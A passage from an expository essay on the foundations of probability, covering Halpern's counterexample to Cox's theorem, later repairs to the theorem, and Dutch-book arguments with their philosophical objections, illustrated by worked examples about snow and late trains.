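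Some of Cox's admirers doubt that he ever claimed everyone must use a single probability distribution. In an email discussion in May 1999, Paul Snow complained that others had turned Cox's work into such a law. Van Horn answered that an argument must be judged on its merits, whatever its author believed. Halpern, who described himself as "a fan of probability", agreed on that point but found neither Cox's argument nor Jaynes's convincing.

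### Halpern's twelve points

The most damaging objection to Cox's theorem concerns the density requirement. Jeff Paris noticed in 1994 that Cox's proof needed such a condition. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern then showed that the theorem can fail without it, in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999).

Halpern imagines twelve possible states of the world, or points, in four groups of three. Each point has a weight, and for most purposes plausibilities are shares of weight. For example, the first three points have weights 3, 2 and 6, so point 1 has plausibility 3/5 given that the truth is point 1 or 2, and 3/11 given that it is one of the first three. The other groups work the same way, with much larger weights (the last group's are 3 × 10^18, 2 × 10^18 and 14 × 10^18).

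Halpern then changes this ordinary probability assignment in one way. Whenever the supposition leaves points 10, 11 and 12 all open, he moves a tiny amount of weight, δ, from point 10 to point 11. Point 10 therefore has plausibility (3 − δ)/19 given the last group, instead of the ordinary 3/19. If the supposition leaves only points 10 and 11 open, no weight moves, and point 10 has plausibility 3/5.

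Each group fixes one value of F. The first input in the table is the plausibility of the group's first point given its first two points, and the second is the plausibility of those two points given the whole group. F must return the plausibility of the first point given the whole group.

| Points | Weights, in proportion | First input | Second input | F must return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 : 2 : 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
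| 4, 5, 6 | 5 : 6 : 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3 : 8 : 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 10, 11, 12 | 3 : 2 : 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

Associativity fails for x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19. The second and fourth rows give F(x,F(y,z)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19, while the first and third rows give F(F(x,y),z) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. No rescaling can turn the system into probability, because F would then be multiplication on the new scale and would have to be associative.

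The system meets all of Cox's requirements except density. Halpern proves that if δ is small enough, there is a strictly increasing, infinitely differentiable F with the values in the table. Under any one supposition, the plausibilities of incompatible propositions add as the sum rule requires, and S(x) = 1 − x. The problem arises only in relating plausibilities under different suppositions, where the product rule would require 3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19. A system can therefore obey the sum rule and meet every requirement except density, yet violate the product rule in a way that cannot be repaired.

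This is possible because the system's set of propositions has a gap. Cox's argument from grouping requires three propositions, where the first has plausibility 11/19, the second has 5/11 given the first, and the third has 3/5 given the first two. Each neighbouring pair of these values occurs somewhere among the twelve points, but all three never occur in a row, so no proposition gets two different plausibilities. The density requirement rules out such gaps, but no finite set of possibilities can meet it.

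Halpern regarded this as a serious restriction, because many domains of interest in AI are finite. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, point out that versions of the theorem with the density requirement don't apply even to rolling a pair of dice. Halpern did not take his counterexample as a reason to abandon probability, because he thought there were many other justifications for it. He also conjectured that any system meeting Cox's assumptions must be close to one that can be rescaled into probability, though he left open what "close" should mean. His counterexample fits the conjecture, since it differs from probability only by the tiny amount δ.

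### What Cox had assumed

Halpern had written that nobody who had proved a version of the theorem, including Cox, seemed to see that the associativity equation must hold for all values of x, y and z. In 1998, Snow replied to an earlier conference version of the paper and pointed out that Cox had seen this and explicitly assumed it in 1946. In a follow-up published in December 1999, Halpern called his remark a "glaring inaccuracy" and withdrew it.

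Halpern then argued that the correction weakens the case for the theorem. Any smooth associative F is multiplication after a rescaling, whether or not it has anything to do with plausibility, so assuming associativity for all numbers means assuming most of the product rule. That assumption is also insufficient, because the proof of the sum rule needs S to satisfy y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)) for all x and y, including values that no proposition has. The theorem holds for finite domains under both assumptions, but Halpern found it hard to regard the second as natural. The only justification he could see for requiring such equations to hold for all numbers was that the other assumptions imply them for some of the values that propositions have.

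This criticism seems fair. Both equations compare two ways of reaching the same proposition, so they follow from logic for the values that occur, but not for the remaining values, where there is no proposition to compare.

### Coins, tickets and triangles

Halpern offered two better ways to recover the theorem. One is to add events unrelated to the subject, such as coin tosses, until the plausibility values leave no gaps. A single extra event is enough to break the twelve-point example. Suppose someone draws a ticket that has plausibility 3/5 of being red, given that the truth is point 4. Point 4 has plausibility 5/11 given points 4 and 5, and those two points have plausibility 11/19 given the second group, so the three values that were missing from the example, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, now occur in a row. Given the second group, the plausibility of "point 4 and a red ticket" must equal both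 F(3/5, 5/19), which is (3 − δ)/19 in the table, and F(3/11, 11/19), which is 3/19. These values differ, so F cannot stay the same once the ticket is added.

Halpern objected that this variant makes the reasoner take a view on events that were never of interest, and requires those views to satisfy all the conditions. His other variant requires the same F and S across many domains, each of which can be finite as long as together they leave no gaps. The ticket can then belong to a separate problem and still rule out the F of the twelve points. Halpern thought this fit the outlook of Cox and Jaynes, who wanted one notion of plausibility for every subject. But both variants exclude any notion of belief with only finitely many degrees.

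Van Horn saw no reason to want such a notion. He wanted a general logic, and argued in his 2003 tutorial that mathematics would hardly have progressed if every new subject had needed its own rules. He also denied that a finite domain has only finitely many plausibilities, because the same proposition can have different plausibilities in different states of information. If someone knows only that a point lies on the perimeter of a right triangle, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should be low for a short, wide triangle and high for a tall, narrow one. It should change smoothly in between, so one proposition is enough to produce a continuous range of values. Snow made a similar point about objective probabilities, which a believer can adopt however finely graded they are.

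These replies are good, but they change what the theorem is about. They defend density as a condition on a general method for assigning plausibilities that must handle tickets, triangles and anything else. Someone who has such a method and meets the other requirements must follow the rules of probability on some scale. The replies don't show that a finite collection of plausibilities, taken by itself, has to fit a probability distribution after rescaling, and Halpern's twelve points remain a counterexample to that claim.

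### Repairs to the theorem

Several authors have looked for a more natural requirement than density. Arnborg and Sjödin use what they call refinability. Roughly, it must be possible to split a case into finer cases without learning anything about the original ones. The red ticket is a refinement of this kind, since it splits point 4 in two. According to Van Horn, their theorem covers finite domains and replaces the condition on "not" with one on "or", which requires the plausibility that one of two incompatible propositions is true to be a strictly increasing function of their separate plausibilities.

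Terenin and Draper instead require consistency under repetition. If a set of possible outcomes satisfies the axioms, then so must the set of outcomes for two independent runs, such as the rolls of a pair of dice. This requirement excludes Halpern's example, because with enough runs of the twelve points, the 3/5 can come from one run, the 5/11 from another and the 11/19 from a third. Terenin and Draper also assume a form of continuity, which gives them additivity for infinitely many incompatible propositions. Earlier versions of the theorem lacked this.

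Clayton and Waddington (2017) replaced the whole proof. According to Van Horn, they derive both density and the strictness of F from assumptions they find more intuitive, without solving any equations for F and S. One of these assumptions is that consistently renaming the propositions leaves every plausibility unchanged. In certain simple situations, they conclude that a probability is the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible ones. They need eleven assumptions in all.

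### Four requirements without F

Van Horn's 2017 theorem grew out of that work and needs only four requirements. None of them refers to F, S, density or real numbers, and plausibilities need not be comparable at the start. The plausibility of A given X depends only on the formulas A and X, where the premise X contains everything the reasoner knows.

The first requirement is that replacing A or the premise X with a logically equivalent formula doesn't change the plausibility of A given X. The second is that introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation, such as "let D stand for snow and a late train", doesn't change it either. The third is that adding irrelevant information to X has no effect, where "irrelevant" means sharing no symbols with A or X. The last is that if A implies B given X, but B doesn't imply A, then A is strictly less plausible than B.

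The three-valued system of "no", "unknown" and "yes" passes the first three and fails the last, as does every other system with finitely many values. "Below −10 degrees", "below −9 degrees", "below −8 degrees" and so on form a chain in which each proposition implies the next, and a long enough chain needs more values than any finite scale has. Halpern's complaint about finitely many degrees of belief therefore applies here too, but they are now excluded because of the ordering that logic already provides.

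The proof works by counting. Suppose the premise is that it snows or the train is late, or both. This leaves three combinations: snow with a late train, snow with a punctual train, and a late train without snow. The proof introduces a new symbol for each combination, rewrites everything in the new symbols, and drops the old ones, all of which the first two requirements permit. "Snow" has become "the first or the second of three alternatives, exactly one of which is true", so its plausibility can depend only on the numbers 2 and 3. Adding the irrelevant information that exactly one of ten lottery tickets wins splits each combination into ten, so 2 out of 3 becomes 20 out of 30. By the third requirement the plausibility stays the same, so only the ratio matters. The last requirement ensures that a larger ratio means a higher plausibility.

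The plausibility of A given X is therefore, up to a relabelling that keeps the order, the share of the combinations allowed by X in which A is true. The product rule follows directly. In the example, snow has plausibility 2/3, a late train given snow has 1/2, and both together have the product, 1/3.

The four requirements also give Shafer's numbers for Sirius. With no premise, "life" is true in two of the four combinations of life and planets, so its probability is 1/2. The premise that life needs planets removes one of those two combinations, which lowers the probability of life to 1/3. The Bayesian reply to Shafer now follows from the four requirements, but so does the result he disliked, that a proposition about which the reasoner knows nothing gets a probability of exactly 1/2.

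### Counting and learning from experience

The 2017 theorem gives the same weight to every combination of truth values that the premise allows. Rudolf Carnap had rejected this uniform measure decades earlier, because adopting it would amount to a principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". Suppose the propositions are "the train is late on day 1", "the train is late on day 2", and so on, and the premise is that the train was late on each of the first 30 days. The train is late on day 31 in half of the remaining combinations, so the probability of another late train is 1/2, the same as at the start.

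This result comes from the third requirement. "Late on day 1" and "late on day 31" are separate symbols, so the requirement makes each irrelevant to the other unless the premise connects them. Carnap's preferred measure violates the requirement because it makes them relevant to each other from the outset.

Van Horn replies that Carnap left the connection between days out of the premise. Anyone who expects the past to be a guide to the future believes something about how the days are related, and should include that belief in the premise. Van Horn shows how to do this with hidden propositions. Suppose the line is never late, late half the time, or always late, and each day is in one of two hidden states. On a line that is late half the time, the train is late in the first state and punctual in the second. For two days this gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The train is late on day 1 in six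 of them and late on both days in five. A late train on day 1 therefore raises the probability of a late train on day 2 from 1/2 to 5/6, even though every combination still has equal weight.

The reply succeeds, but the resulting probabilities depend heavily on which hidden propositions are assumed. With only two kinds of line, never late and always late, one late train makes the next one certain to be late. With very many kinds, spread evenly between never and always late, the probability that the next train is late rises from 1/2 to about 2/3 after one late train and to about 31/32 after thirty. With no hidden propositions, it stays at 1/2. All of these reasoners satisfy the four requirements and obey the product rule, yet they disagree about how a late train on Monday affects the probability of one on Tuesday. Van Horn accepts this and quotes Jaynes, who held that there is no general rule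 of induction and that different rules correspond to different prior information.

The theorem therefore gives unique probabilities only relative to a premise, and it assumes that the reasoner has one. Van Horn raises the possibility that some background knowledge consists of "soft" relationships, which are tendencies for propositions to be true together, and leaves open whether formulas can always express them. The theorem applies to a reasoner with such knowledge only if someone can first translate the tendencies into propositions, and different translations can give different probabilities.

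## The argument from betting and the objections to it

Cox's theorem gives probabilities only after plausibilities are rescaled, and its proof assumes that they fill a range without gaps. The betting argument requires neither the rescaling nor the gapless range. It starts from prices, which already have a scale, and it applies directly to the three numbers for snow and the late train.

A bet on a proposition pays a fixed sum, called the stake, if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false. A person's betting quotient is the price per unit of stake at which they will either buy or sell the bet. Someone whose betting quotient for snow is 0.5 will buy or sell a bet with a $1 stake for 50 cents, and one with a 60-cent stake for 30 cents.

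Ramsey and de Finetti had different reasons for linking credences to such prices. Ramsey assumed that a person's preferences reveal their degrees of belief, at least under ideal conditions. Someone more confident of snow than of rain, for example, would rather have a prize that pays out if it snows than the same prize if it rains. De Finetti wanted a way to measure credences, following physicists such as Ernst Mach and Albert Einstein, who tied the meaning of a quantity to some possible observation. Critics usually say that de Finetti defined a credence as a betting quotient, but Berkovitz argues in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that he used betting only to measure credences. De Finetti worried that people might hide their opinions from a bookmaker, or might not value money in proportion to its amount. Neither problem could make a betting quotient misrepresent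 a credence if the two were the same by definition.

### A loss in every outcome

De Finetti's *La prévision* (1937) uses a called-off bet for a late train given snow. The bet pays its stake if it snows and the train is late, and nothing if it snows and the train is on time. If it doesn't snow, the seller refunds the price. Baratgin explains that these three outcomes match de Finetti's three values for "if" statements. The fair price per unit of stake serves as the credence in a late train given snow.

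The system in the running example gives 0.5 to snow, 0.6 to a late train given snow, and 0.4 to both snow and a late train. Suppose it trades at those prices, in dollars, with a bettor who chooses the bets.

| The system's trade | Snow, late train | Snow, punctual train | No snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a bet on "snow and a late train", stake 1, for 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Sells a called-off bet on a late train given snow, stake 1, for 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.60 | 0 |
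| Sells a bet on snow, stake 0.6, for 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Total | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Each trade is fair by the system's own credences, but together they lose ten cents whatever happens.

Apart from their initial cost, the two trades other than the called-off bet have three possible results. If it snows and the train is late, the system collects a dollar and pays out 60 cents, gaining 40 cents. If it snows and the train is on time, it loses 60 cents. If it doesn't snow, no money changes hands. Buying the called-off bet for 60 cents would give the same results in all three cases. The system sells that bet, which cancels these results and leaves only the initial cost of the other two trades, $0.40 − $0.30 = $0.10.

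The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let c be the betting quotient for "A and B", r the quotient for the called-off bet on A given B, and b the quotient for B. If the bet on B has stake r, the payoffs cancel in every outcome and the system loses c − r × b. If c − r × b is negative, the bettor takes the opposite side of each trade, and the system loses r × b − c. The sure loss is therefore the gap between P(A and B) and P(A|B) × P(B), and it disappears only when the product rule holds. If b is zero, c must be zero, but r can be anything. These trades therefore don't determine a conditional credence when the supposition has zero credence, which is also the case where Hájek found that the ratio gives no number.

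The sum rule has a similar proof. Suppose the system gives 0.30 to snow with a late train and 0.15 to snow with a punctual train, but 0.50 to snow. It will sell separate bets on the two kinds of snowy day for 45 cents in total, and buy a bet on snow for 50 cents. If it snows, the system collects a dollar on snow and pays a dollar on whichever other bet won. If it doesn't snow, no bet pays. Either way, the system loses five cents. If the separate credences added up to more than 0.50, the bettor would reverse all the trades.

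For each of the remaining rules, a single bet is enough to guarantee a loss for a system that breaks it. A system that gives 0.9 to "it will snow or it won't" will sell for 90 cents a bet that is certain to pay the buyer a dollar. A system with a credence above 1 will pay more than a dollar for a bet that can't return more than a dollar, and one with a negative credence will pay someone to take a bet on which it may also owe them a dollar.

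Hájek points out in his survey of Dutch-book arguments that the bettor doesn't have to be clever or hostile, since a fool or a benefactor could offer the same bets by accident. The bettor also needs no special knowledge of the weather or the trains, because the system loses money on a Dutch book whether the train is late or on time. Someone who knew that the train would be late could also win money from the system, but the system would have won that bet if the train had been on time.

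### Why coherent prices are safe

The threat of a sure loss is a reason to obey the rules of probability only if obeying them prevents such a loss. Hájek offers the analogy that everyone who breaks a given rule will eventually die, which is no reason to keep the rule because those who keep it die too. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently supplied the missing half of the argument with the converse theorem, which states that if a set of betting quotients obeys the rules of probability, no finite set of bets at those quotients guarantees a loss.

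The proof uses averages. Suppose the system lowers its credence in snow with a late train to 0.3. The three outcomes in the table then have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. A buyer of the called-off bet gains 40 cents with probability 0.3 and loses 60 cents with probability 0.2, so the buyer's average gain is 0.12 − 0.12 = 0. Every bet at a coherent price has an average gain of zero, and so does every combination of such bets. A combination that lost money in every outcome would have a negative average gain, so no such combination exists.

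The blog post *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* proves both theorems with a single picture from de Finetti. One axis is the credence that the train will be late, and the other is the credence that it won't. The truth is at (1, 0) if the train is late and at (0, 1) if it is on time. The coherent credences are the points on the line between them. A system with credences of 0.7 and 0.4 is off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.65, 0.35). The direction from that point to the system's credences determines what the bettor sells, which here is equal amounts of both bets. The system pays $1.10 for a pair of bets that always returns $1.

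With more propositions, the line becomes a solid figure with a corner for each possible outcome. If the system's credences lie outside the figure, the bettor can use the nearest point on it to construct a set of bets that wins in every outcome. If they lie inside the figure or on its edge, the system at least breaks even in some outcome, whatever the bets.

The converse theorem depends on what counts as a sure loss. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can obey the rules of probability, judged only by the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and still pay for a bet that is certain to lose, such as a bet that some surface is both red and green all over. One reply is to count a loss as sure only if there is a mechanical procedure for inflicting it.

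### The largest guaranteed profit

Doubling every stake doubles the loss, so the size of the loss means little unless the total stake is fixed. Andrews and Sarkar measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the same number as a penalty in training. The bettor divides one unit among the available bets, buying some and selling others, to maximise the profit in the worst outcome. This is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. This maximum is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

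For the credences of 0.7 and 0.4, the best plan is to sell the system half a unit of each bet, which guarantees a profit of 0.05. The closest coherent credences are 0.65 and 0.35, which each differ from the stated ones by 0.05. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the guaranteed profit from the best plan always equals the largest difference between the stated credences and the closest coherent ones.

They illustrate this with an unusually incoherent set of answers from a model about a stock's return on the next day. The model assigned a credence of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one standard deviation, and 0.8167 to either happening. The first two credences add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor can buy a third of a unit on each of the first two outcomes and sell a third of a unit on either happening, for a guaranteed profit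 of about 0.011. The closest coherent set raises the first two credences by 0.011 and lowers the third by the same amount.

For one half of the proof, suppose that some coherent set of credences differs from the stated credences by at most e. The bettor's expected profit, calculated with the coherent credences, is then at most e per unit staked on each bet, and so at most e per unit staked overall. The profit in the worst outcome can't exceed the expected profit, so the guaranteed profit is also at most e per unit staked.

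The other half treats the problem as a game. The bettor chooses the stakes, and an opponent chooses probabilities for the outcomes to minimize the bettor's average profit. The opponent could do just as well by picking the one outcome that is worst for the bettor, because an average is never below its smallest term. By the minimax theorem, it makes no difference who moves first. If the opponent does, the bettor's best response is to put the whole stake on the credence with the largest error. The opponent therefore chooses the probabilities that minimize the largest error, which are the closest coherent set.

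Andrews and Sarkar's program covers only plain bets, but the proof also works for called-off bets with one change. Money changes hands on a called-off bet only if the condition is true, so the bettor's average gain is the error in the conditional credence multiplied by the probability of the condition. In the snow example, the trades in the table have a total stake of 2.6 and a profit of 0.10, or about 0.038 per unit staked. No other set of bets on these three credences earns more per unit staked. The closest coherent credences are about 0.538 for snow, 0.362 for snow with a late train, and 0.671 for a late train given snow. The conditional credence is off by 0.071, which becomes 0.038 when multiplied by the 0.538 probability of snow.

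The guaranteed profit can therefore be tiny even when a conditional credence is badly wrong. Suppose a system gives 0.01 to snow, 0.003 to snow and a late train, and 0.9 to a late train given snow. Given the first two numbers, the third should be 0.003/0.01 = 0.3. But the guaranteed profit from a one-dollar called-off bet and the two accompanying bets is only $0.009 − $0.003 = $0.006.

Andrews stresses that the theorem works in both directions. If the guaranteed profit is zero, no other test of the same answers could find a violation of the rules of probability. Asking about more events might still reveal one, because adding events can raise the guaranteed profit but never lower it.

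### When a price is not a credence

The argument infers a fault in someone's beliefs from a sure loss, so it has to assume that their credences match their betting prices. Sometimes they don't match. For example, someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may reasonably gamble at bad odds for a chance of getting it. De Finetti proposed keeping the stakes small, but Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with small bets.

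Another solution is to replace money with utility, a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person. But utility is usually defined through a theorem that also goes back to Ramsey. The theorem shows that if someone's preferences meet certain conditions, such as not being circular, a utility function and a set of probabilities can together represent them. Hájek observes that this may make the Dutch-book argument redundant, since the theorem already supplies the probabilities.

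The value you place on a called-off bet can differ from your conditional credence, as Hájek illustrates with an example adapted from the philosopher Colin Howson. You may think that if the CIA is spying on you, you will probably never know, because it hides its surveillance well. Your credence that you will know, given that it is spying, is then low. But a bet that you will know, called off if the CIA is not spying, is worth a lot to you, because it goes ahead only once you find out that the CIA is spying, and you then win it.

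The price fails to match the credence because the bet depends on what people find out, while the credence concerns what is true. On Berkovitz's reading, de Finetti excluded such cases by assigning probabilities only to events that someone can verify. This restriction doesn't affect credences about snow and trains, but it rules out credences about anything that would leave no trace.

### The package principle

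The system in the table could accept each of the three trades on its own but refuse all three together. To rule this out, the argument must assume the package principle, that a collection of bets is worth the sum of what the bets are worth separately. The philosophers Frederic Schick and Patrick Maher have objected to this principle. If the system can calculate that the three trades together lose ten cents, it can turn down the last one without changing any of its credences.

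The principle fails in some everyday cases. A person with four dollars who needs two for the bus might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not on both, because losing both would mean walking home. Hájek adds a case in which making one bet changes the chance of winning another. He is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so a bet on Labour would make him less confident about her mood.

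Measuring the stakes in utility solves the problem of the bus fare but not that of the wife's mood. A defender could restrict the argument to bets that don't affect each other, but then it would not apply to someone who violates the rules of probability only where bets do affect each other.

Neither problem is serious for small bets on snow and trains. A ten-cent bet doesn't change the weather, and it is hard to see why a fair trade should become unfair because of two others that leave its payoff unchanged. The more serious worry is that the package principle already contains much of the conclusion. In the proof of the sum rule, separate bets on the two kinds of snowy day together pay the same as a single bet on snow. The principle makes the pair worth the sum of the separate prices. Since the argument equates prices with credences, the sum rule follows. Anyone who doubted that credences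 add would have the same reason to doubt that these prices do. Without the package principle, the argument establishes only the rules that need a single bet, namely that credences lie between 0 and 1 and that logical truths have credence 1.

The principle is false for infinite collections. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat any finite number without penalty, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever else she takes, but taking them all gets her expelled. This undermines the betting argument for extending the sum rule to infinitely many propositions, but not the argument for the finite rule.

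### Separate prices for buying and selling

The argument also requires a single price at which the believer will both buy and sell, which most traders don't have. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory in which a person has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for each bet, and may refuse to trade in between. Someone who knows little about the railway might buy the called-off bet on a late train given snow for up to 50 cents, sell it for 70 cents or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between.

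Such prices avoid a sure loss if at least one probability distribution fits between all the buying and selling prices. Suppose this person buys a bet on snow for up to 40 cents and sells it for 60, and buys a bet on snow with a late train for up to 25 cents and sells it for 40. The coherent credences 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 fit between these prices, so no bettor can guarantee a profit. But the person has no single credence in any of the three propositions. Someone with no evidence could buy only at zero and sell only at a dollar without ever facing a sure loss.

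For someone with separate buying and selling prices, the betting argument establishes an inequality in place of the product rule. The buying price for "A and B" must not exceed the selling price for A given B multiplied by the selling price for B. If the person in the example raised the buying price for snow with a late train to 45 cents, a bettor could sell them that bet and buy the other two from them at 60 and 70 cents per dollar of stake. The product of those two selling prices is 0.42, so the person would lose three cents in every outcome.

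One defence of the single price is to imagine a situation that forces people to have one. The person must post a betting quotient, and an opponent then chooses the stake and decides who buys. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter argued from such cases that coherence is a general requirement. But the Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the best number to post may differ from the person's degree of belief. Suppose someone knows a statement is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood, but has no idea which. Posting 0.5 guarantees that an opponent can win, while posting 0 or 1 at least has a chance of being right. Even so, it would be strange to conclude that the person should be certain either way.

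Practical decisions don't require people to settle on a single price either. A commuter may have to choose between the train and the bus, but the choice doesn't reveal an exact probability at which they would have switched. Walley's alternative seems to me to survive these replies, so the product rule holds as an equation only for someone who already has sharp credences.

### Sure gains

The system can also make the trades in the table in reverse. If it sells the bet on snow with a late train for 40 cents, buys the called-off bet for 60, and buys the bet on snow for 30, it gains 10 cents in every outcome. These trades are also fair by its own credences. Hájek uses the term "Czech book" for the resulting argument that one ought to violate the rules of probability because doing so makes guaranteed gains possible. Taken at face value, this argument cancels the Dutch-book argument.

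Hájek's own solution is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Someone with the coherent credences 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 would then accept all three trades in the same offer and also gain ten cents. Selling the bet on snow with a late train for 40 cents is favourable, because they think it is worth 30, and the other two trades are fair. Both coherent and incoherent believers can therefore make sure gains, but only incoherent believers can accept a set of bets that is sure to lose.

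This restores the asymmetry between loss and gain, but it doesn't show that incoherence is unwise in practice, because someone surrounded by generous bettors might do very well with incoherent credences.

### Loss or inconsistency

Real bettors of either kind are rare, and anyone can refuse to bet. Hájek compares the threat of a Dutch book to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. You can avoid dying there by never going, but the possibility is hardly a reason to stay away. Even a real danger might be the wrong kind of reason to be coherent. The philosopher David Christensen imagined a Bayesian police force that tortured everyone with incoherent credences. People would then have an excellent reason to be coherent, but the threat of torture wouldn't show that anything was wrong with their beliefs.

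Ramsey's text suggests a better reading. He wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on how the options were presented, "which would be absurd". The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this into the view that the rules of probability are conditions for valuing bets consistently, however one describes them. The sure loss only illustrates the inconsistency. In the snow example, buying the bet on snow with a late train and selling the bet on snow together have the same payoffs as a called-off bet bought for 60 cents. The system values the pair of trades at ten cents and the called-off bet, at that price, at zero. It therefore values the same prospects in two different ways, whether or not anyone exploits this.

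On this reading, it doesn't matter that there are no bettors, but the argument still relies on the package principle to value the pair of bets. The reading also fits some rules better than others. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may give the theorem a credence of 0.9. This violates the rule that logical truths have credence 1, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the person need not be valuing one thing in two different ways.

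In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized*, Christensen (1996) objects that Skyrms misidentifies the fault. Suppose someone is more confident of snow than of "snow or rain". The mistake seems to be in their beliefs, and it would still be there if they had no preferences. Skyrms's reading explains this mistake only if having a belief necessarily includes having certain preferences about bets.

Christensen argues that a defender of probabilism can't consistently say that a belief's connection to its matching preferences is part of what makes it that belief. If it were, the same should be true of the belief's connections to other beliefs, and anyone strongly confident in snow would have to be strongly confident in "snow or rain". But the rules of probability are worth recommending only if people can break them, so connections between beliefs must be able to fail. There is no reason to think the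 connection between beliefs and preferences is any more secure.

In Christensen's version, a credence justifies regarding certain odds as fair, other things being equal, even if it produces no willingness to bet. If someone can work out from the odds alone how to make a sure profit, there is something wrong with the odds, and so with the beliefs that justify them. Christensen doesn't present this as a proof. He recognises that expected utility theory, which already assumes probabilities, uses the same link between credences and fair odds, but he thinks people can find the link plausible without knowing the theory.

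The package principle is a problem here too, because beliefs might justify each of three bets without justifying all three together. Christensen later replied by considering "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally. For them, the value of the three bets together is the sum of their separate values. He argued that if incoherent beliefs are defective in simple agents, the same beliefs must be defective in anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that the example shows a fault only in the combination of those beliefs with those preferences, and that the beliefs might be harmless with other preferences.

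Berkovitz rejects the demand to separate beliefs from their use. For de Finetti, probabilities were meant to guide people under uncertainty, so credences that fail as a guide are defective as credences. Calling this defect merely practical assumes that de Finetti's view of probability is wrong. The reply works for someone who shares that view, but it gives no reason to adopt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes only that incoherent credences make someone's valuations of bets self-defeating if the credences determine those valuations in the standard way. According to the entry, there is little reason to think that every degree of belief must be connected to value in that way.

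## Where the arguments from logic and from betting differ

Cox's theorem and the Dutch-book argument both lead to the product rule and the sum rule, so people often cite them as two proofs of one result. Jaynes, who built on Cox's work, long believed that he agreed closely with de Finetti, but was surprised to find only "a loose philosophical agreement". He blamed de Finetti's treatment of infinite sets. *De Finetti's theory of probability and its Jaynesian critique* (Velupillai, 2015) reports that Jaynes also had aesthetic, strategic and pragmatic objections to basing probability on coherence, and tries to answer them. The two arguments can lead to different conclusions even in finite cases, such as the three numbers about snow and a train.

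Both arguments assume that a credence is a single number, and Hájek points out in his survey of Dutch-book arguments that the betting argument can't establish this. Both also need a logic. A loss is "sure" only if it occurs in every logically possible outcome, so the choice of logic affects which losses count as sure. Hájek reports Weatherson's argument that intuitionistic logic is the right one for betting because someone has to verify the outcome of a bet. The dispute over the law of excluded middle is therefore a problem for the betting argument as well as for Cox's theorem.

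### Where addition comes in

In the betting argument, addition comes from the package principle, which makes two bets together worth the sum of their separate prices.

Norton (2021), in *The Material Theory of Induction*, argues that the idea of a fair bet already includes the addition rule. Suppose someone bets that each person in a telephone directory was born on a Monday, always with the same stake and the same betting quotient q. If a fraction r of them were born on a Monday, a buyer gains r − q per unit of stake on average, and a seller gains q − r. Buyers and sellers do equally well only if q = r. The same is true of the other six days, and the seven fractions add up to 1. Norton concludes that anyone who assumes fair betting quotients has already assumed the rules of probability.

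The Dutch-book argument needs only betting quotients that the person regards as fair, and the person can be wrong about that. But a definition of "fair" can assume part of what the argument is meant to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a bet fair if its expected value is zero by the person's own betting quotients. Its formula weights the outcome "not A" by 1 − Q(A), where Q(A) is the quotient for A, instead of by the person's quotient for "not A", so it assumes that the two quotients add up to 1. A defender can avoid this by defining a fair bet as one that the person is equally willing to buy or sell.

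Cox derives the sum rule, which holds for the rescaled numbers, from requirements that don't involve addition. Norton objects that these requirements seem natural only to someone who already has probability in mind, and he offers superadditive measures as cases that violate them. A measure is superadditive if, when A and B are incompatible, it gives "A or B" a higher value than the sum of the values it gives A and B. Some of these measures, including many of Shafer's belief functions, do violate Cox's requirements, but others satisfy them all.

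### Three rescaled systems

Suppose a system has an ordinary probability for every proposition but states the square of that probability. If it gives probability 0.6 to the evening train being late, it states 0.36 for "late" and 0.16 for "not late". These numbers are superadditive, since they add up to 0.52 rather than 1. They obey the product rule, because the square of a product is the product of the squares. The number for a proposition's negation is a decreasing function of the number for the proposition, S(x) = (1 − √x)², which takes 0.36 to 0.16. If the underlying probabilities leave no gaps between 0 and 1, the system meets all of Cox's requirements.

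Suppose an AI system squares probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, giving it a credence of 0.36 that a train will be late and 0.16 that it won't. Jaynes would accept these credences, because they satisfy Cox's equation w(A)^m + w(not A)^m = 1 with m = 1/2, and he calls the value of m irrelevant. But if the system uses them as prices, it will sell a $1 bet on "late" for 36 cents and a $1 bet on "not late" for 16 cents. It collects 52 cents and has to pay out a dollar whether or not the train is late, so it loses 48 cents.

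A second system states u = 2p/(1 + p) in place of the probability p. This leaves 0 and 1 where they are and raises everything in between. If it states x for "A given B" and y for B, the value it states for "A and B" is

xy/(2 − x − y + xy)

and it takes the value for a denial from S(x) = 4(1 − x)/(4 − 3x). It also meets Cox's requirements, but its stated numbers break the product rule. The table shows the same opinions about the morning train on three scales.

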